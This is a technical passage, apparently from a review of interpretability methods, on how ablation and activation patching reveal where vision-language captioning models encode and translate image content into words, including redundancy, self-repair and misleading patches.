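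Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, removed objects without an autoencoder. They ran the object's name through the language model, took the resulting vector $t$ from a hidden layer and edited every image position $h$ for which $h \cdot t$ was positive:

$$h' = h - \alpha\, \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t.$$

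With $\alpha = 1$, this edit removes the component along $t$. But Jiang and colleagues used $\alpha = 3.5$ for LLaVA-1.5 and $\alpha = 1.5$ for InstructBLIP because these values had the greatest effect. At 3.5, a component of 2 becomes −5, so the edit reverses the component's sign, much as a negative clamp does.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO photographs, trying to remove one mentioned object at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, hallucinated objects disappeared from the caption 86.0% of the time and real ones 6.9%. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3% and 16.2%. They conclude that hallucinated objects have a weaker presence in the image positions and are easier to remove.

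When the researchers used the same kind of edit to remove the directions of all the real objects in a caption together, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 14.6% to 15.2% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 15.0% to 17.3% in InstructBLIP. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that hallucinated words are so uncertain that any disturbance removes them.

In practice, nobody knows beforehand which objects are hallucinated. To identify them, Jiang and colleagues translated the vectors at the image positions into word probabilities at every layer, took the highest probability for each object, and treated objects below a threshold as hallucinations. On 500 photographs, removing them cut the number of hallucinated objects from 583 to 444 in LLaVA-1.5 (23.8%) and from 564 to 419 in InstructBLIP (25.7%). These baselines used beam search. Ordinary greedy decoding produced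 fewer hallucinated objects (532 and 512), and the reductions relative to it are 17% and 18%.

The edit took place inside the language model, at layer 19 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 1 in InstructBLIP, and used a direction derived from text. It shows that the decoder's representation of the image can support a hallucinated word, but not whether that support came from the encoder or the language model's own layers. It is just as hard to tell whether real objects survived the edit because of the encoder, since by layer 19 the language model may already have copied their content from the image positions to the positions where it writes the caption.

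## Does the encoder or the decoder turn image content into words?

If ablating part of a captioning network removes "dog" from the caption, the network needed that part to write the word. But the part did not necessarily store the concept of a dog. It may have detected the dog, by responding to dogs and not to cats. It may also have converted earlier layers' detection of the dog into the word, or only passed the information along.

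In an invented example, an encoder unit outputs 1 for a photograph of a dog. An attention head copies this value to the position where the model generates the next word, and a decoder unit there adds 4 to the score of "dog". Zeroing any one of the three lowers the score by the same 4 points, so the change in the caption doesn't show what each one does. Testing the model on other inputs can help distinguish their roles. The head would copy a value for "cat" just as well, and the decoder unit might also add 4 to "dog" when the model completes "The animal that barks is a" without a picture.

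### An encoder trained without text

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for where image content becomes words in a captioner whose encoder and decoder were trained separately. The encoder, BEiT, was trained on images without any text, and the decoder, GPT-J, is a 6-billion-parameter language model trained only on text. Both stayed frozen while a single matrix between them was trained on captioned images to map each of BEiT's 196 patch vectors to 4,096 numbers, the size of GPT-J's word vectors.

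If the matrix translated images into words, a patch showing a snowboarder should be projected near the vectors for words such as "snow". For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, the nearest vocabulary entries were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". The researchers found the five entries nearest to each projected vector for 1,000 COCO images and used CLIPScore to compare them with the image. On the paper's scale, the projected vectors scored 19.17, about the same as random vectors at 19.22. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62, and nouns from human captions scored 27.89.

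The projected vectors must contain image content, because GPT-J has no other information about the picture and still captions it about as well as it does with a CLIP encoder. But the vectors do not resemble the word vectors GPT-J normally receives as input. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J itself translates the image content into words.

### Decoder units that promote words

They looked for the translation in GPT-J's feed-forward networks, which have 16,384 units in each of 28 layers. If unit $k$ has activity $A_i^k$ at position $i$, the feed-forward network adds

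$$m_i = \sum_k A_i^k\, w_k$$

to the residual stream, where $w_k$ is a fixed vector for each unit. Passing $w_k$ through the model's final layer shows which words the unit promotes. One unit in layer 14 is active on horses and promotes "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Schwettmann and colleagues call such units multimodal neurons.

To find the units that mattered for a caption, they took its first noun $c$, with score $y_c$ before the softmax, and computed

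$$g_{k,c} = Z_k \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_k},$$

where $Z_k$ is the unit's value just before its nonlinear function. That function turns 0 into 0, so setting $Z_k$ to zero silences the unit. If the score changes in a straight line as $Z_k$ falls to zero, then $g_{k,c}$ is exactly the amount by which zero ablation would lower it. Otherwise it is a first-order estimate. One backward pass through the network gives the estimate for every unit, whereas ablating them one at a time would take 458,752 runs per image.

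Activation times gradient can be a poor estimate of how much zeroing a unit lowers the score when the unit's effect levels off. Suppose the score is $10h/(1+h)$ and the unit's value $h$ is 4. The score is then 8, and zeroing the unit would lower it to 0. But the slope at $h = 4$ is only 0.4, so the estimated fall is $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$.

Schwettmann and colleagues decoded the 100 highest-scoring units for each image and dropped about half of them because they promoted mostly word fragments or punctuation. The words from the remaining units had a CLIPScore of 23.43 with their own image, compared with 21.74 when the researchers shuffled the pairings. Both scores are averages of each image's best unit, so the 1.7-point difference is a fairer measure of how well the words fit than the 23.43 alone, which is almost as high as the score for GPT-J's captions.

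The researchers then ablated the units in order of their scores. Ablating the top 6,400, about 1.4% of the $28 \times 16{,}384 = 458{,}752$ units, lowered the probability of the caption's noun by 80% on average. Ablating the same number of random units from the same layers had little effect.

Schwettmann and colleagues ranked the units by their estimated effect on a word, then tested them on the same word in the same image. A unit that affects every caption could rank as high as one that responds only to horses. The 80% result shows that the ranking finds influential units, but not that they are specific to a concept. In a separate check of specificity, Schwettmann and colleagues selected units for ten ImageNet classes using one set of images, and found that the units were more active on new images of their own class than on those of other classes. This is evidence that the units respond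 selectively, but not that their effects on captions are specific to a class.

The captions changed gradually as more units were ablated.

| Units ablated | Dog and cat | Surfer | Man with horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |
| Top 50 | a dog and a cat | a man in a kayak on a lake | a man and his horse |
| Top 100 | a lion and a zebra | a man in a kayak on a lake | the soldiers on the road |
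| Top 800 | a tiger and a tiger | a man in a kayak | the soldiers |
| Top 6,400 | a tiger | a girl in the water | the soldiers |
| Random 6,400 | a dog with a cat | a man surfing on a wave | a man and his horse |

Even with 6,400 units ablated, the first caption still mentions an animal and the second still mentions water, so some image content probably still reached the output. This would be expected if the ablated units mainly promote particular words, but also if they distinguish dogs from other animals, which would be a form of detection inside the decoder.

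### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) question whether visual tokens should be compared with input word vectors, because a language model's vector for a word changes from layer to layer as the model adds context from the rest of the sentence. They ran 2.99 million short image descriptions through each language model, stored the vector of every word at eight layers, and looked for the stored vectors nearest to each visual token. A patch of a tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

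GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words described the patch, a related idea or something elsewhere in the image. Across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of visual tokens had at least one suitable word. Comparing the tokens with input word vectors instead gave 32%, and decoding them through the output vocabulary gave 24%.

Visual tokens entering the language model most resembled text vectors from its middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16. The projector may therefore supply image content in a form that the language model normally reaches only after processing text through several layers. If the same is true of BEiT and GPT-J, the projector did part of the translation into words, and Schwettmann and colleagues' projected vectors looked random because they were compared with text vectors from the wrong layer.

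Three of the 15 models used DINOv2, an encoder also trained without text. Most of their visual tokens were interpretable, even though the projector was the only part trained on captions. Their captions were worse, averaging 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for models that used CLIP or SigLIP, a similar text-trained encoder. Evidently, an encoder that has learned no words can still supply content that a projector can align with language.

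The 68% figure may be somewhat too high. All the stored descriptions are of images, so common words such as "sky" have a fair chance of fitting any photograph, whereas the older methods use the full vocabulary, which includes many word fragments. Random vectors would be a useful baseline, as they were for Schwettmann and colleagues. The method also measures only resemblance, and a visual token can resemble a word that the decoder never uses.

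### Decoding the visual tokens layer by layer

Neo and colleagues followed the visual tokens through LLaVA-1.5 with the logit lens, which applies the language model's final vocabulary layer to a vector from an earlier layer to show which word the model would predict if processing stopped there. They used 170 COCO images with fairly large objects and counted how many of the object's visual tokens decoded to its name.

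In the best layer for each image, 23.7% of the object's image tokens decoded to its name. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL 2B, the figure was 6.5%, and the best layer averaged 25.1 of 29. Choosing the best layer separately for each image raises these percentages, but counting only the object's name lowers them, because it excludes tokens that decode to other words describing the object. Some tokens on a patterned sweater, for instance, decoded to "cross" and to "diam", probably the start of "diamond".

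The visual tokens thus become more word-like inside the decoder, although LLaVA was never trained to predict words at those positions. But the description may not depend on all of these words. In a picture of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers that might have been counts. Ablating those tokens did not change the description, and the numbers still appeared in the logit lens. Neo and colleagues suspect that the language model produces these numbers as a by-product.

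### Blocking the flow between positions

Blocking attention between two positions tests whether the decoder uses that connection. Neo and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 the same 100 images and open questions as in their token ablation, and started its answers with "It is a". They then blocked attention from chosen visual tokens to the last position, where the model predicts the object's name. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy without blocking.

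| Blocked connection | Layers 1–10 | 5–14 | 11–20 | 15–24 | 21–31 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and one ring to the last position | 100 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 89 | 67 |
| Other visual tokens to the last position | 88 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 98 | 82 |
| Earlier rows of visual tokens to the bottom row | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Direct transfer from the object's tokens matters most in the middle and later layers, while the rest of the image contributes more in the early layers. Layers 15 to 24 have the largest effect, so the last position may receive much of the information it uses before the visual tokens become most word-like, around layer 26.

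Ablating the object's tokens and one ring of neighbours made 87% of these answers wrong, but preventing the last position from attending to those tokens in every layer made only 33% wrong. Much of the object's content must therefore be able to reach the answer indirectly, perhaps through the words of the question or the "It is" that precedes the last position.

### Does the decoder first gather the image into a few tokens?

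In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) propose a different route for image information. They studied questions that require a fact as well as a picture, such as which city a pictured building is in. In LLaVA, about the last 36 visual tokens contributed most to the words "this building" in the first attention layer. Attention in the middle layers then carried information from those words to the last position.

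Neo and colleagues tested whether LLaVA summarizes the image in the bottom row of visual tokens. Blocking all attention from the other rows to that row had no effect (see the table), so they concluded that LLaVA does not rely on such a summary to identify objects.

This does not fully rule out Basu and colleagues' account. The bottom row contains 24 tokens, so 36 tokens fill a row and a half. More importantly, visual tokens have not exchanged any information within the language model before its first attention layer. Whatever the late tokens contribute there must have come from CLIP, where every patch can draw on every other. Blocking attention inside the language model would not remove a summary that CLIP had already made.

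The evidence for the late tokens is also indirect. Basu and colleagues calculated the size of the vector that attention adds from one position to another, but a large vector may have little effect on the answer. Replacing the last 36 tokens with average vectors and asking the same factual questions would test their account more directly.

They did intervene in a separate experiment on layers. They replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the question no longer depended on the picture, then restored activations from the original run. Restoring feed-forward layers 1 to 4 recovered the original answer best. When the text-only version of the language model answered similar questions, restoring layers 4 to 7 worked best.

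This experiment cannot show what happens at the visual tokens. In LLaVA, they come before the question, and each position draws only on earlier ones, so changing the question does not alter their activations and restoring them would have no effect. The early layers that Basu and colleagues identified are therefore the ones that matter at the words of the question.

Palit and colleagues instead found an effect in BLIP's late layers. When they added noise to the image encoder's output, restoring single activations helped mainly in the last of the 12 layers that process the question and the last three of the 12 that write the answer. They suggest that the image may not matter until those layers, or that the last layers may override weaker contributions from earlier ones. BLIP's question layers also use the image encoder's output repeatedly, so the noise could corrupt an activation again after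 an early restoration.

### Disturbing decoder units during captioning

In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) looked for decoder units that both detect an object and influence the word for it. They used MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to the language model Llama 2, and 90 COCO images showing 30 kinds of object. For each image, they digitally removed the object and found the decoder units whose activations changed. They then kept those with a high activation-times-gradient score for the object's name.

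They then added random noise to the selected units at all image positions and generated new captions. Suppression is the share of captions that no longer named the target object. Retention is the share of captions for other objects that still named them. For comparison, they selected the same number of units using Schwettmann and colleagues' score and using a method by Haowen Pan and colleagues based on activations and output weights.

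| Selection method | Suppression | Retention | Where most units were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and Takagi | 0.77 | 0.70 | Middle to later layers |
| Schwettmann and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.37 | Earlier layers |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.74 | Final layer |

Units selected with Schwettmann and colleagues' score removed the target word about as often but damaged other captions much more. This supports the concern that ranking units by their effect on one word also selects units that many captions depend on. Sato and Takagi's test is also stricter in that they selected units on one photograph and tested them on all three photographs of the same object.

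However, the noise was extremely strong. Its standard deviation was 40, 80 or 120, whereas a unit qualified if removing the object changed its activation by more than a threshold, which was between 0.8 and 2.5 in the listed examples. Some captions broke down completely. Disturbing Schwettmann and colleagues' units turned the description of a bear into a long string of the letter R, which counts as successful suppression because it does not contain "bear". When Sato and Takagi's own units were disturbed instead, the bear became a "large, dark-haired man" on the same rocks, a much more specific change.

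### Changing attention heads

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, looked for attention heads that specialise in one kind of word. They rebuilt each head's output from the vectors that the final layer uses to score colour words, and ranked the heads by how much of the output's variance this reconstruction explained. They then reversed the sign of the 16 highest-ranking heads' outputs in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, while it captioned Flickr30k photographs. They repeated the experiment for words about sentiment and quantity, and also tried multiplying the heads' outputs by 5.

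The table gives word counts and CIDEr scores relative to the unaltered model, where 1 means no change.

| Kind of word | Count, sign reversed | CIDEr, sign reversed | Count, multiplied by 5 | CIDEr, multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Sentiment | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.97 | 0.90 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.93 |

Reversing 16 random heads from the same layers did not reduce the number of colour words, which had a relative count of 1.15. In one example, reversing the colour heads removed only the word "pink" from "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater".

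Reversing a head, like a negative clamp, pushes the model away from a word as well as removing the head's support for it. The 0.18 therefore shows that reversing these heads can suppress colour words, but it probably overstates how much the captions normally depend on the heads.

The selection method also favours heads that translate colour into words over heads that detect it, because it looks for heads whose output already points towards colour words. A head that carries colour in another form would score poorly. The loss of "pink" does not show that the decoder lost information about the sweater's colour. One could test this by reversing the same heads and asking the model to choose another object of the same colour, without naming the colour.

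*Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026) selected heads by how strongly they attend to visual tokens, regardless of what the heads output. Such heads are good candidates for passing image content along. In PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model, a second model rated 83% of the original captions accurate. Ablating the top 5, 10 and 20 of these heads lowered this to 81%, 78% and 66%. With 50 heads ablated, the captions relied heavily on generic phrases, as one would expect if the language prior were filling in for missing image content.

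The experiments used 100 to 200 images, so the falls of 2 and 5 points could be due to chance, though the fall of 17 points is less likely to be. Without a comparison with ablating random heads, it is unclear how much of the damage came specifically from losing image content. Accuracy on questions was 72% with 5 or 10 heads ablated, and did not fall below its original 68% with 20.

In another test, Shanbhag and colleagues copied visual-token activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 of the 18-layer decoder. The predicted words hardly changed, with an average KL divergence of 0.20. The same operation on text positions gave 34.23. They conclude that the decoder leaves visual content largely unaltered until late in processing. However, the text positions may have already received the visual information used for the prediction before layer 15, in which case later changes to the visual tokens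 would not affect it. The comparison with text is also uneven, because the text positions include the one that predicts the next word, and resetting it to an early state directly disrupts the prediction.

### When the prompt changes the visual tokens

A visual token inside the decoder can contain more than image content. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, placed a question before the image in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, so that the visual tokens could use its words. Most of the images showed a few coloured shapes. A linear classifier could predict from an object's visual tokens whether the question was about that object. Its accuracy was near chance in the early layers and highest in the middle to late ones. With prompts that did not ask a question, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

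The researchers then computed the average difference between an object's tokens when the question was about it and when it was not. Adding this difference to another object's tokens made the model treat that object as relevant too. For example, when Qwen2.5-VL had to count green shapes and the picture contained one, adding the difference to a blue cross could change the answer from 1 to 2. These interventions changed about 60% of the correct answers in the counting task and nearly all in the other two, more than random vectors did. They also worked on COCO photographs.

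In later layers, a prompt about an attribute such as shape or colour increased that attribute's component in the visual tokens. When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens partway through the decoder, the model became less confident in the correct answer. This suggests that processing at the visual positions contributes to the output, so they do more than store the encoder's results.

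The experiments used questions, but the same problem could arise in captioning whenever the prompt comes before the picture. Ablating a visual token inside the decoder could then remove an instruction about what to describe as well as information about the object. Ablating the encoder's output avoids this because the prompt has not yet affected that output.

### Testing one concept at every stage

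These experiments are hard to combine because they use different models, tasks and concepts. Schwettmann and colleagues say they did not investigate how earlier representations produce the concepts in their decoder units. A more decisive experiment would follow one concept, such as "dog", through the encoder, projector and decoder of a single model.

With a linear projector, the choice between the encoder's output and the projector's output makes no difference. If $P$ is the projector's matrix and $d$ is a direction of length one for "dog" in the encoder's output $h$, then

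$$P\big(h - (h \cdot d)\,d\big) = Ph - (h \cdot d)\,Pd.$$

With a linear projector, removing the dog direction before the projector is the same as subtracting its projected version afterwards, so both interventions must produce the same caption. They can differ in LLaVA-1.5, because its projector is nonlinear. To learn whether the encoder detects dogs, the experimenter would also have to intervene in the encoder's earlier layers.

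Each ablation also needs more than one test. For a picture of a dog, the caption shows whether the model still writes "dog". Asking "What sound does this animal make?" tests whether the model still has information about the dog when the answer is a different word. Having it complete "The animal that barks is a" without a picture tests whether it can still write "dog" from text.

| Role of the ablated part | "dog" in the caption | "bark" in answer to the question | "dog" from text alone |
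|---|---|---|---|
| Detects dogs in the image | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Translates dog content into the word | Lost | Kept | Probably lost |
| Passes image content along | Lost, often with other objects | Lost if it uses the same route | Kept |

These predictions are uncertain because the decoder might activate its "dog" units as an intermediate step in producing "bark", or use different units to produce "dog" from images and from text. To test the order of the stages, the experimenter would remove the dog direction in the encoder, check whether the decoder's "dog" units became inactive, and then restore only those units to their original activations. If "dog" returned to the caption but the model still could not answer what sound the animal makes, those units would be enough to produce the word but not to restore the other information about the dog that the encoder had supplied.

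## When does an ablation mislead about where a concept is stored?

With a suitable replacement value and careful scoring, an experimenter can tell whether an ablation removed image content from a caption, but this does not by itself show where the network stored that content. A caption can stay the same after an ablation because another part of the network holds the same content. An intervention can also change a caption even if the network never stored the concept at that location.

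### Two units with the same content

Suppose two encoder units have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, which are both 1 on a photograph of a dog and 0 on a photograph without one. The log-odds of "dog" appearing in the caption are $4\max(h_1, h_2) - 2$.

| Photograph | Intervention | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | None | 0.88 |
| Dog | Set either unit to 0 | 0.88 |
| Dog | Set both units to 0 | 0.12 |
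| No dog | None | 0.12 |
| No dog | Copy either unit from the dog run | 0.88 |

When two units redundantly encode "dog", ablating them one at a time will make it look as if neither matters. Patching them one at a time will give a recovered fraction of 1 for each, so a researcher may conclude that whichever unit they tried first is where the network stores "dog". Neither unit can be singled out as the one that holds the concept, because each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Ablating both together reveals the redundancy.

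Ablating a single visual token can also have almost no effect on a model's output. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Intermediate States*, replaced single visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT with a padding vector and measured how much the probabilities of the most likely next words changed. For most tokens, the Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.000001 and 0.00001, where the maximum is about 0.69. The differences were so small that the researchers worried about rounding errors and switched to removing blocks of 3 × 3 tokens.

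A token whose removal changes almost nothing can still carry recognisable content. When Yang and colleagues gave the model only one visual token, from a patch showing a carrot, it answered "Carrot" with a probability of about 80%. They repeated the token 24 times to imitate a row of the image, because without the repetition the model often output a refusal. In another picture, removing one token from its 3 × 3 block lowered the score for "Soup" by about 3.5. Removing the whole block from the full picture lowered it by only 0.3, presumably because other tokens also showed the soup.

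Redundancy can also develop inside the decoder as attention copies content from one position to another. In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked seven models questions about blurred, noisy or dark pictures. The models could answer the same questions correctly from the clean versions. At a chosen decoder layer, the researchers copied activations from the clean run into the degraded run, either at all the image positions or at all the text positions after the image. In a band of layers whose width depended on the model, either copy alone was enough to recover the answer.

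The same measurement also shows the effect of damaging activations instead of restoring them. Let $I$ and $T$ be the activations at the image and text positions, with subscripts $c$ for clean and $d$ for degraded. Restoring the text positions in the degraded run produces the same state, $[I_d, T_c]$, as damaging the image positions in the clean run. The two interventions must therefore give the same answer. Within the band, this means that damaging the image positions does not destroy the answer, even though those positions still hold enough information to restore it.

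### Redundant heads and heads that each do a little

A small effect from a single ablation can also mean that many parts each contribute a little. If 20 attention heads each add 0.5 to the score of "dog", ablating one removes 5% of their total contribution. The 20 single effects then add up to the effect of ablating all the heads together. With redundancy, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as in the two-unit example, where ablating either unit alone has no effect but ablating both has an effect of 4 log-odds.

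In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5 to name the main object in COCO photographs in one word. They blocked each attention head's access to the image by replacing the image's keys and values with averages. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the object's score.

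They then ablated many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model that predicts the score from which heads are intact. Across ten models, it explained more than 77% of the variance on average, so much of the heads' influence is additive. But there was also evidence of redundancy. Kim and colleagues scaled the score to run from 0 with all heads ablated to 1 with all intact, ranked the heads by their fitted contributions, and counted two things:

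- how many of the top heads they had to keep, with all others ablated, for the score to exceed 0.8
- how many of the top heads they had to ablate, with all others intact, for it to fall below 0.2

The second count was much larger than the first, and the difference grew with model size. If the heads' contributions were additive, the two counts would be equal, because both require heads that supply 80% of the total. Evidently, the remaining heads could supply much of what the top heads had supplied.

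In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared ablating attention heads one at a time with ablating them together. They showed models objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. Ablating a small group of heads often changed the answer from "red" to "blue". In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed under the group ablation stayed the same when each head was ablated alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. A search that ablates one head at a time can therefore miss much more in some models than in others.

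Testing every combination is rarely possible, because a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and a concept may have more than two copies. Ablating random groups, as in Kim and colleagues' method, covers more combinations in fewer runs. An experimenter who already suspects a backup can ablate it together with the original part.

### When later layers offset the loss

In the two-unit example, ablating the first unit does not change the second unit's activation. In other cases, later parts of the network change their activity after an ablation and make up for some of its effect, which researchers call self-repair.

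In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated an attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. They replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top word.

After a layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top word's score, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. The ablated layer's own contribution best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The model had been trained without dropout, which an earlier hypothesis had proposed as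 the cause of such backups.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon for individual attention heads in several families of language models and on ordinary text. They define it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect},$$

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct word's score. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

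Some of this repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before computing word scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Suppose the unnormalised score of "dog" is 6, one head supplies 1 of that, and the stream has size 10. The normalised score is 0.6, and removing the head would lower it to 0.5 if the stream's size stayed the same. But if the removal also shrinks the stream to 9, the score becomes 5/9, or about 0.56. The score then falls by less than half the expected amount, even though no other component changed its output.

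Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for at most roughly 30% of self-repair, and warn against treating the figure as precise. Using mean or resampled activations instead of zeros does not remove the problem. For a head they chose as a clear illustration, the stream shrank on all the examined words under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resampling.

An ablation can also understate a part's effect when a later unit normally offsets some of that effect. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score of "dog" and a later unit subtracts 1.4 in response. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such units often provided much of this compensation, but that the units involved varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small model, no unit was among the ten that compensated most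 on more than 16% of the words examined.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair more generally. They had four language models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half the effect on the verdict. They then moved those neurons' signal in steps from its value on a statement to its value on the opposite statement, rather than deleting it. If a backup switches on only after a failure, its response should stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 instead responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the original signal.

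Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The two studies used different tasks and measured different parts of the network, so both figures may be right. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose outputs were connected with words for truth or falsity, so 52 of 68 is not an estimate of how common opposition is in general.

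### Does self-repair happen in captioning models?

No published experiment appears to demonstrate self-repair in a captioning model. Kim and colleagues suggest self-repair as one reason single heads had small effects in LLaVA-1.5, but they did not measure whether other heads changed their contributions. When Shanbhag and colleagues ablated ten of PaliGemma's image-reading heads, the attention that had clustered on the main subject spread out, and the captions got worse. The rest of the network evidently did not compensate fully, but it could have compensated in part.

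A LLaVA-style decoder is a language model, and additional training on images probably doesn't remove self-repair entirely. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven language-model families, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between the contributions of adjacent layers was about −0.2. Earlier work cited in the paper found positive similarities in vision transformers, so results from language decoders may not apply to image encoders.

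There is some evidence of compensation in image models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) removed blocks from a vision network in pairs and larger groups, and compared the results with those of same-sized disturbances unrelated to what the blocks computed. The compensation depended on the blocks' content, not only on the size of the disturbance.

An experimenter can detect compensation in a decoder by ablating a part twice, once letting all later parts recompute and once holding them at their original activations. If the concept's word becomes less likely in the second run than in the first, later parts were compensating in the first. This comparison fails for an encoder unit, because the unit affects the caption only through later layers, and holding them all fixed would block its effect entirely. The experimenter has to hold fixed only the units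 suspected of compensating. If "dog" disappears from the caption only when those units are held fixed, changes in them had kept it there.

### Content that goes around the intervention

An ablation can also fail because image content reaches the decoder by another route. *TAB* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied this in change captioning, where a network describes the difference between two pictures. It compared an ordinary captioner, whose last image-comparison layer has 12 attention heads, with one that has a single-head bottleneck in place of that layer. Both had learned from marked examples to attend to the changed object.

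On pairs of photographs that differed by one object, the ordinary captioner correctly reported a change 99.97% of the time. Zeroing its attention to the image patches did not alter this figure. The same ablation reduced the bottleneck model's figure from 99.93% to 0%, as it always reported that nothing had changed. Replacing the attention map with one centred on the true change increased how often the bottleneck model named the right object from 88.92% to 91.49%, but hardly helped the ordinary model, which went from 89.78% to 89.80%.

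The ordinary model may still use the pictures even though its captions did not change. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that information leaks past the edited attention. The summary vector that the decoder receives has already gathered image content in earlier layers, and a skip connection can carry that content past the edited layer. The bottleneck removes this skip connection and multiplies the layer's output by the total attention to the patches. When that total is zero, the decoder receives the same input for every pair of pictures, so the fall to 0% follows from the design.

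The comparison does not isolate the effect of having one head, because the skip connection and the multiplication also changed. Restoring only the skip connection in the bottleneck model would test for the suspected leak. In an ordinary captioner, the experimenter can replace the layer's entire output, including what the skip connection carries. If this changes the caption but replacing the attention output alone does not, the content was bypassing the attention.

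A null result also needs evidence that the intervention can have an effect. Bhutani and colleagues checked that zeroing each site they studied changed at least one answer, and that restoring all the clean activations at the first site reproduced the clean answer. Without such checks, a site could look unimportant only because the software never applied the ablation.

### Places that control a concept without storing it

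Activation patching can identify where existing content passes through a network, but the best place to change the output may be elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for facts in language models in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They used causal tracing to estimate which layers held a fact, then edited the weights of different layers to make the model state a new one. The tracing results did not help predict which layer was best to edit. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success far better than tracing did.

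The results are compatible because editing a layer can change the output even if the network normally stores the fact elsewhere. Similarly, steering a captioner by changing a layer's activations does not by itself show that the layer normally stores the concept.

A classifier can also find content at a place where it no longer affects the output. In five models, Bhutani and colleagues could still decode information about the answer from layers where restoring activations at the image positions no longer repaired the answer.

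*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more misleading case, in which patching along one direction succeeds through a normally inactive pathway. In an invented example, a layer has two units with activations $(a, b)$. The first is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats but has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 on every photograph but would strongly affect later layers if it changed. The information the captioner actually uses about the animal, $r$, is carried outside these units and is also 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The log-odds of "dog" over "cat" are $3r + 6b$.

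An experimenter now patches from a dog photograph, with activations $(1, 0)$, into a cat photograph, with activations $(-1, 0)$, along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference between the two activations is $(2, 0)$, and its part along $v$ is $(1, 1)$. The patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second unit is now active, so the log-odds rise from −3 to $-3 + 6 = 3$, the value for a real dog photograph. The recovered fraction is 1, although neither unit affects the caption in ordinary use. The patch activated the second unit with information from the first. This change is off-distribution, even though the source was a normal photograph.

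Copying both units in full reveals the problem, because it produces $(1, 0)$ and leaves the log-odds at −3. Copying only the second unit also has no effect, because that unit is 0 in both photographs. In a real network, finding that copying the whole layer has no effect suggests the same problem but doesn't prove it, since the layer may also contain content that makes "dog" less likely and cancels a real effect.

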